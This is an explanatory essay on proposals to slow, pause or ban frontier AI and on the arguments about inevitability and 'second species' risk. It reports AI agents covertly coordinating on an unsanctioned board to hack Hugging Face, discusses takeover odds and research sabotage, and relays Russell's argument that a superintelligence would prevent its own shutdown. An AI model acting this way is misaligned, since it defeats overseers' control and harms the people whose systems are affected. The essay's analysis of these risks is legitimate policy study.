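# Whether Slowing or Pausing Advanced AI Can Change Its Outcomes

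## What would it mean to slow or pause AI, and which outcomes could change?

Proposals to slow or pause artificial intelligence (AI) concern the most capable AI systems and the few companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and their competitors in China. The proposals range from a two-week wait before a company may use a new model in its own research to a worldwide ban. Some people think all of them are futile, arguing that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does, and that a less capable species cannot shape its fate once a more capable one exists. Others reply that preparation, agreement between rivals or a deliberate slowdown could change when advanced AI arrives, what condition it is in and what consequences it has.

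### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. It includes models that companies use internally but have not released, so a rule covering only commercial releases would let developers keep improving their strongest models. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop and run those models. Developers use it for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A government can therefore restrict training while leaving customers' services running, and several proposals depend on this.

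Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a system's goals may diverge from the intended ones in ways that appear only when the system gets more autonomy or capability. So if tests find no problems in this year's model, that is only weak evidence that next year's model will be aligned.

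Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for the end point, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says nobody has reached it. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a process already starting across the industry. The looser sense suits the debate about slowing down better, because any slowdown would have to take effect while humans are still involved in the work.

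Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) similarly describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word now has a second meaning in American news. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump officially renamed AI as a whole "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, so the White House accord of that name is about AI in general.

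### Slowing, pausing and banning

In a slowdown, or pacing, AI capability keeps advancing, but more slowly than developers could manage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a small slowdown that Anthropic adopted in November 2026, under which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

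The wait delays a company's use of each new model to develop the next. Human researchers and older models continue the work in the meantime, so each generation arrives later by at most the length of the wait, and by less if the researchers use the time well. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will produce six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait would then add at most twelve weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add roughly twelve to eighteen months.

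The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a much stronger version in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The rule would have the largest effect where AI contributes most to research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will have much effect have little reason to object. It would also delay when an AI capable of sabotaging research could take part in it.

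A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier models, with a date or condition for restarting. In the AI Futures Project's design, the US government would order companies to stop improving their frontier models, including internal ones. It could enforce the order by requiring them to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, so they would still earn revenue but have no compute left for training. The group sees the pause as lasting only until there are rules under which training can safely resume. It acknowledges that the pause would be imperfect, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and human engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

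A ban either has no planned restart or ends only when demanding conditions are met. The 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. It does not propose prohibiting AI in general, and predicts that existing kinds of AI tools will bring health and prosperity.

A pause and a ban differ in practice in what happens if nobody acts. Training restarts when a six-month pause ends unless someone prevents it, whereas under the Statement's terms development stays stopped until scientists and the public accept it. The distinction is not sharp, because a pause with a restart condition that nobody can meet is a ban in practice. People also define the other terms differently. The AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing, while Amodei wrote in September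 that pacing does not mean halting model training.

### Four outcomes that a delay might change

People who disagree about whether slowing AI would "work" often have different outcomes in mind: whether anyone ever builds advanced AI, when it arrives, what condition it arrives in (how well its developers understand it and who controls it), and how it then affects the world. The claim that advanced AI is inevitable concerns only the first. It doesn't settle the other three without a further argument that timing and preparation make no difference.

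Slowing AI could make an AI takeover less likely even if it doesn't stop companies from building AI that surpasses human experts. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. In this example, the period lasts a year and a half at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the US government caps the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group chose these figures as an example and is highly uncertain about them. Companies go on to build AI that surpasses human experts in both scenarios, but the policy lowers the chance of a takeover by about 35 percentage points. The remaining 40% chance helps explain why some people consider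 a slowdown insufficient.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. It depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. These factors all concern the condition of the AI, and none of them requires that nobody build it.

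A delay can change the consequences of an AI system without changing the system itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that developers might have to pace their work to leave "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A model that can break into computer systems does less damage if it appears after their owners have repaired the weak points.

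A pause can also delay an AI system without changing anything else. If developers do nothing differently during a six-month delay, the same system arrives six months later and is no better understood. Even if a delay improves understanding, it may change who controls the technology. If one country's companies slow down and a rival's do not, the most important AI may end up being the rival's.

### How the proposals developed

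*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, was the first of these proposals to reach a wide public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter, and its page lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key developers. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI development could continue.

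No leading developer observed the pause proposed in the 2023 appeal. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the letters, notes that outsiders led by Elon Musk launched that appeal and that no core figures from the leading companies joined it. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

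The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that it called for a global ban and no longer for a temporary pause. The coalition was unusually wide. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among more than 50,000 early signatories. The total later passed 134,000. This breadth is good evidence of public unease, but weaker evidence of what the companies would accept.

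By the middle of 2026 the worry had spread inside the AI companies. One reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of AI research. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, and Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code need not mean eight times the progress. But by September, Amodei judged that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation of models.

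The other reason was that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted outside their instructions. In the most serious case, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a days-long hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called such behaviour a warning shot.

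Employees of the companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They also wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

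The signatories asked for a way to slow or pause AI development but did not specify when it should be used. The Decoder notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and that the signatories disagree with one another. Comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* support this. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, could imagine an urgent need for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

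The letter's influential signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous in the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The count had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when US congressman Gottheimer (2026) added his support in *STATEMENT*. Because the signatories were a modest share of the workforce, the letter is better evidence about the views of senior researchers than about those of staff as a whole. In an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

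According to Huxiu, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control were the greater danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too soft and doubted that "security measures" would contain a machine that was improving itself.

In September Amodei went further than the letter and called for slowing down now. Altman and Musk responded favourably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). People outside Anthropic responded coolly to the outline of a law that Amodei published in November, according to Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

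### The main positions

Those who want to build fast trust the companies to manage the risks as they go. The White House took roughly this position in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms to the industry as press ahead, project optimism and police itself. Those who want to pace development, including Amodei, consider a stop infeasible and undesirable but would limit progress to a speed that safety work can match. Häggström wants development to stop now, and compares merely slowing down to driving a little less quickly through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Others would save a pause for a more dangerous stage. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about acting today, but the group is confident that aggressive restrictions would be warranted from roughly the point when AI fully automates software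 engineering. Their median estimates for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. Supporters of a ban would prohibit building superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

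## Is advanced AI bound to be built?

Some people who call advanced AI inevitable mean that somebody will build it eventually if science continues. Others mean that somebody will build it soon, in roughly the form companies are pursuing now, and that trying to stop them is futile. The long-run claim is much easier to defend but has much less bearing on whether to slow down.

The fullest recent case for inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way. They conclude that companies will build AI agents that replace human workers outright, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that assist workers. For example, a person with a better vacuum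 cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect the same to hold for virtually every job.

This argument is about full automation, which does not require superintelligence. Someone could therefore accept it and still hope that governments would stop development once AI could do every job as well as a typical worker. But it would be hard to keep development from going further, because such AI could also do AI research.

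The argument that advanced AI is bound to be built has four premises: inventions depend on earlier ones, independent discovery is common, isolated societies develop the same technologies, and nobody can forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

### Do inventions come in a fixed order?

Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the way technologies depend on earlier ones the tech tree, and hold that people discover it and cannot choose its shape. Few would dispute that technologies depend on earlier ones. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to put all major inventions on one timeline and show the connections between them, including a surprising one between the revolver and the film camera.

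An invention can't arrive before the technologies it depends on, but it can arrive long after them. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the seatbelt as an example in a February 2025 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A seatbelt doesn't require a car engine, so people could have had it ready when cars began to spread, but they waited decades for it. Differential technological development means deliberately choosing the order of inventions so that protective ones arrive before the dangers they guard against.

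Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, made this idea central to *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize. The title names Mechanize's view after John Calvin, the theologian who taught that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago argues that people at a given technical level can choose what to work on first, and he gives renewable energy as an example. Governments and investors funded it while it was still uncompetitive because they worried about the damage from burning coal and oil, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost.

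Dafoe thinks differential development is very important but hard to do. It requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing the consequences of each well enough to pick the better one. Anyone who could reliably spot the next workable step could build a business on it, so it is hard to find an opening that nobody else is pursuing. Dafoe also suspects that claims about the lasting effect of early choices are often overstated, because some technologies were much more viable than their rivals. Even so, Dafoe regards the whole field of AI safety as a case of differential development, because it tries to put more effort into safety than the market would.

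To set a latest date for advanced AI, Barnett and colleagues need evidence that inventions follow quickly once they become possible, and they use GPT-4 as an example. From the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, they infer that enough compute to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Dafoe makes a similar argument about AI breakthroughs in general. Researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before compute was cheap enough to use them. Once compute is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody will probably find what earlier researchers missed.

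Drago replies that people brought modern AI forward by making choices that did not look profitable at the time. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to establish, but the GPT-4 example doesn't rule it out. GPT-4 came quickly after people had made those choices, and nobody can tell from that one case how long it would have taken without them.

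### How often do people invent the same thing twice?

If several people usually hit on an invention independently, stopping one of them changes little. Mechanize's founders cite some famous cases. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France worked out the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also observed that people had been noticing this pattern independently since at least the early nineteenth century.

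A list of inventions that several people made independently doesn't show how many others had only one inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. The rate for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

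Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for an ordinary scientific idea if its first discoverer gave up. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54–67%. Clancy warns that the yearly chance may change, since later knowledge could make a missed idea easier to find or more obscure.

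These numbers are strong evidence against multiple discovery as a general rule. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because most papers and patents are minor and few people are pursuing the ideas in them. Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and several of the world's richest companies are trying to build advanced AI.

The similar progress of those companies is still weak evidence of independent discovery. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, points out that they adopted the same training methods in the same years, and that the few people who can advance the frontier keep moving between them. These people take what they know with them, so closing one company would probably change little, while restricting all of them would leave far fewer people elsewhere who could repeat the work.

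### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features the two civilisations shared, including irrigation, gridded streets, the concept of zero, currency, kings and tax-collecting bureaucracies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

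Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, and that the Maya built a road over sixty miles long without having wheeled vehicles. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. The recipe for Roman concrete was also lost for nearly two thousand years, and large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own. So people either have some choice about which technologies to pursue, or do not always find the best one.

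In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, objects to dismissing these examples, as a determinist might, because they come from societies that were not properly technological. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monumental buildings, roads and standing armies, it is circular to say that all civilisations converge on them. The surviving evidence is also skewed. For example, the Kushan built wooden towers near modern Peshawar in the second century that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down.

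Scientists cut off from each other by war are a better test, because they started from the same knowledge. Clancy describes how journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late after 1914. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subfields that Americans barely touched. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that the Soviets had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. But the new contact did not clearly transform the quality of American mathematics. Isolation had a clearer effect on which results each side had than on how far each side got.

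In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy concludes that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms eventually appear in one way or another. Machines that do intellectual work look like a major paradigm. How developers train them and how well anyone can inspect them look like details in this sense, and Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends partly on them.

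### Competition

The premise about advantage matters most, because the founders of Mechanize use it to explain away the exceptions. They accept that a country can give up a technology that has a close substitute, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power while it still had coal and gas. They call human cloning a genuine exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge. They think nobody can forgo a technology like nuclear weapons, which quickly gives whoever has it an overwhelming advantage. They put AI in the same class and expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

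Dafoe proposed a mechanism for this in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. A new technology makes new ways of living possible, and at first each group can choose whether to adopt it. Once one group uses it to become richer or better armed, the others have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Eventually, most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted the technology. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This would explain why historians see people making choices when they study single inventions, but see trends that nobody chose when they study whole centuries.

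Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them to stop making guns, and by Dafoe's account Japan lost the technology for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to open Japan to trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, the country set out to learn all it could about Western industry. The Japanese had a real choice, but only until a stronger power decided to end it. Milner and Solstad offer more general support in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology because leaders want to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion.

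This is good evidence that technologies spread once somebody has them, but weaker evidence that somebody must build them in the first place. Perry could threaten Japan with steamships because steamships had already been invented, and Milner and Solstad study adoption by states that mostly rely on technology invented abroad. If no country had superintelligence, no country could use it to pressure the rest. A partial answer in Dafoe's account is that people anticipate competition and act before it arrives. Fear of coming second can push a company or a government as hard as a real rival would. But this fear depends on what each side believes about the other, so better information could reduce it.

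The premise also assumes that the advantage goes to the people who build the technology. Borretti thinks the builders would lose control of a superintelligence and gain nothing from the economy it created. If that is right, there is no advantage to compete for. This may not stop anyone from building it, though, because an executive who wrongly expects to stay in control has as strong a motive to build as one who is right.

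### Eventually, soon, and with what results

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the long-run claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify how they will obtain each capability. If people neglect one route, they may reach the same capability by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

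Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though other research continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be the second kind of exception, because the rest of science would carry on. Anyone who accepts the conjecture therefore has to expect such a ban to fail eventually.

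Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will be built, and the wait could be long. Suppose that in every year in which nobody has yet built the technology, there is a fixed chance *p* that somebody will. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero however small *p* is, so the technology is certain to arrive eventually. But the average wait is 1/*p* years, which is two years if *p* is 50% and a hundred years if *p* is 1%. A policy that lowered *p* from 50% to 1% would leave the conjecture true but extend the average wait beyond most people's lifetimes.

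Borretti objects to the word "inevitable" because almost anything will happen over a long enough future, including human extinction, and nobody concludes that it may as well happen today. Borretti would attach a number of years to the word, so that someone might call superintelligence "10-inevitable", which turns a statement about destiny into a forecast that can be wrong.

A date would also help with Drago's complaint that the Mechanize thesis can't be falsified, because its defenders can always decide afterwards that a missing technology didn't offer a decisive advantage or that the world hasn't waited long enough. Their handling of cloning does look a bit like this, but the complaint goes too far. They also give tests that people could apply in advance: whether a technology has close substitutes, how large an advantage it offers, and how fast. By those tests, they have committed themselves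 to a prediction about AI. If governments kept AI from automating most jobs for fifty years after it became possible, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, although its defenders could still call it a delay.

Barnett and colleagues grant that barriers can delay a technology and that regulating its use may be possible, so they don't dispute that a slowdown could change when advanced AI arrives. They oppose delay because they expect full automation to do far more good than harm, which is a separate question from whether anyone can prevent it.

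The arrival of a capability doesn't settle its results either. Bostrom says the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear, the laws and institutions around them, people's choices and chance, and that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, compares the end of British rule in different colonies. Britain was too small to hold its empire for ever, so America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The reply also responds to the image of the stream by pointing out that plenty of the world's water is nowhere near the valley floor, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

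### Does the cost of AI make it easier to stop?

Borretti's more practical argument is that very few people control advanced AI. Frontier development takes hundreds of billions of dollars, so no one is about to build superintelligence alone on a laptop. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. That count is low, but governments could identify and regulate even a dozen companies.

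High costs are consistent with the premise about advantage, because investors spend such sums only when they expect enormous returns. But expected profit alone has not made other projects unstoppable. Borretti notes that English-speaking countries routinely hold up profitable projects as harmless as building a house. It is less clear whether governments want to hold up AI companies too. Borretti thinks the companies have little political power to resist regulation, but the White House's terms of September 2026 left the industry to regulate itself.

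Drago sees talent as another bottleneck. So few people can advance the frontier that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars, and the researcher turned it down. If enough of these people refused to work on full automation, companies could not easily hire replacements. But Drago wrote this in 2025, and AI has since taken over much of the work of AI research, which makes companies less dependent on any particular researcher.

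Falling costs weaken the argument from expense in the same way. Suppose that training an AI system of a given capability costs $100 billion today, and that better chips and methods halve the price every year. After ten years it would cost about $98 million, which thousands of companies could afford. After twenty it would cost about $95,000, which a small laboratory could afford. If the price halved every two years, it would reach these levels after twenty and forty years. A rule that relied on monitoring a few giant data centres would cover every developer at the start but miss many by the end. Falling costs would make Bostrom's neglected route easy, and they are also Dafoe's reason for thinking that a breakthrough would be unlikely to come very late.

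A real stop might hold longer than this calculation implies. Costs fall partly because frontier companies pay for better chips and for research into more efficient methods, and a stop would remove some of that spending. Copying an existing system is also cheaper than working out how to build the first one, and a ban that took effect early enough would leave nothing to copy. Governments could restrict chips or the publication of methods as well as large training runs.

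The concentration of the industry is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence is inevitable within five or ten years, but it is weak evidence that people could hold it off forever. Borretti claims only that people have some control over what happens now. The argument is strongest while frontier AI is still expensive, so governments that want to rely on this argument have a reason to act early.

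### Can believing in inevitability make it true?

Borretti describes how the belief that superintelligence is inevitable affects the people closest to AI. Executives who hold it conclude that they had better build superintelligence first. National security officials see a race that their country has to win. Safety researchers work on making superintelligence go well and never consider whether to prevent it. Each response either makes superintelligence more likely or removes a possible obstacle to it.

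A simple game shows when the belief makes a difference. Take two companies that would both prefer a world in which neither builds superintelligence, but would hate to stop alone. Say that each company values the outcomes as follows:

| | The other stops | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 3 | 0 |
| It builds | 2 | 1 |

A company that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* can expect 3(1 − *p*) from stopping and 2(1 − *p*) + *p* from building, so stopping is better only if *p* is below one half. If both companies are fairly sure that the other will build, both build, and the same holds for stopping, so either expectation proves correct. Expectations stop mattering if building alone is valuable enough. If its value rises from 2 to 4, for example, each company does better by building, whatever it expects of the other.

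A belief that helps make itself true is still true. If depositors expect a bank to fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, they were right. So even if Barnett and colleagues' essay encourages people to build what it predicts, that does not refute it. The game does count against the stronger claim that somebody would build superintelligence whatever people believed. With the first set of numbers, that claim is false even if both companies do build it.

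Dotson (2015) cites research on the social processes that lead people to think a technology is unavoidable, and notes that the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism is well recognised. If a technology can't be stopped, voters have no decision to make about it. Dafoe warns of the opposite mistake. People with a naive view of what they can change will spend their effort on things that competition will cancel out, when they could have had a lasting effect elsewhere.

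Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help accelerate the inevitable. Drago finds this suspicious, since people who truly thought an outcome was certain wouldn't need to work for it, and compares it to Marx calling the workers' revolution a law of history while writing a pamphlet to start one. A company's interest in recruiting is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. The invitation is also consistent with the claim of inevitability, because the founders say people can still choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. But if engineers can hasten automation by joining, enough of them can also delay it by refusing.

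## What does the fate of less capable species tell us?

The power to delay advanced AI would be worth little if a less capable species always eventually loses control to a more capable one. People who expect this usually point to other animals. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but humans decide which forests stay standing. If humans build something that surpasses them as much as they surpass gorillas, humans may end up in the gorillas' position.

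### Four versions of the comparison

The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks in the book *Human Compatible* (2019) whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Russell named this the gorilla problem. Chimpanzees and other species survive "only because we deign to allow it", Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book. On this view, a species can lose control of its future without dying out. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build machines with superhuman intelligence, and that people will then have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves.

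Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo breaks it into four claims:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

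Ngo argues only that there is a significant chance of all this happening "without a concerted effort to prevent it". Someone 80% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all four at 0.8⁴, or 41%. Ngo is most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, the third and the second. The comparison with animals mainly supports the fourth. The history of gorillas doesn't help us predict whether AIs will have large-scale goals of their own, or whether those goals will conflict with people's.

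The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the shortest version of this argument in January 2024. Its one premise is that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith uses it when there is time for only two sentences, and calls it "very far from airtight logic". He means it to prompt an intuition that something dangerous is going on, which people can share while disagreeing about the odds.

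*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a flock that decides to find an owl to help build nests and keep watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first learn how to tame owls. The elder, Pastus, answers that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so they should start with that. Most of the flock flies off to search, and the two or three sparrows who stay behind find taming very hard to work out with no owl to practise on. They keep trying, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer. The fable is about whether to find an owl before learning to tame one. It gives no reason to think that sparrows could never tame an owl, and Bostrom leaves the ending open.

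### Does greater intelligence bring control?

*Second species argument for AI x-risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) points out that elephants have not dominated moths in any clear sense, despite being much more intelligent. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes the same point about elephants and gnats. If intelligence reliably brought control, more intelligent animals should dominate less intelligent ones more often than they do.

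This is good evidence against a general law, but weaker evidence about AI. Elephants don't clear land for farms or dam rivers, so they rarely have reason to get rid of moths. Humans often do such things, and many species have died out as a result. Intelligence may bring little control until a species can plan far ahead and invent tools, and a great deal afterwards. Only one living species has passed that point, so nobody can say from experience how a contest between two such species would go.

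The word "intelligence" also covers many different abilities. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but controls nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even on tests designed for humans, and that this has not helped them. An AI could be worse than people at some things and still overpower them if it were much better at planning, persuasion and technology.

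Grace finds that differences in intelligence have a modest effect among people. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. One answer is that humans differ little in ability compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Grace doubts this, because chess programs took decades to go from amateur level, in the 1950s, to the world champion's level, in 1997. But the programs kept improving, and no human can now beat the best of them. The income figures also describe people who each have one body and 24 hours in a day, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI as it has computers for.

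Another objection is that humans could switch a dangerous machine off. Russell thinks a superintelligent machine would have foreseen this and prevented it, because it cannot achieve its objective when it is off. He compares the suggestion to saying that anyone can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. His argument is convincing if the machine is far more capable than people and pursues its objective relentlessly. Grace questions whether an AI would be that relentless. It might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and forecasts as a manager would but doesn't take every opportunity to raise profits. Such a system would have less reason to resist its owners, however clever it was.

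### Power that belongs to societies

Grace's most important objection is that humans got their power collectively, not from individual brains. Grace compares a Stone Age genius with an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take the genius a whole day, whereas the American can buy drinks shipped from another continent. The American's advantage comes from discoveries that millions of people made, shared and accumulated, and from the markets and communication systems that let people work together. Ngo also argues that one modern person could not take over the Stone Age world. That person would know about steel and antibiotics but would have no mines, factories or colleagues, and could be attacked by people with spears while asleep.

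If this is right, an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human would not be more powerful than humanity. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb. John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, joined the project, but his arrival did not drastically shorten the work. An AI with his ability would face much the same limits.

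Culture and brains are compatible explanations, because culture depends partly on biology. Human brains have about three times the mass of chimpanzee brains, and humans could not have accumulated much culture without evolving language and a talent for teaching. A larger problem for the objection is that an AI learns from what humans have already written, and its copies can work together in large numbers, as the agents behind the Hugging Face hack did. Grace accepts that AIs are probably better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, which could leave them in a stronger position than the simple argument about intelligence implies.

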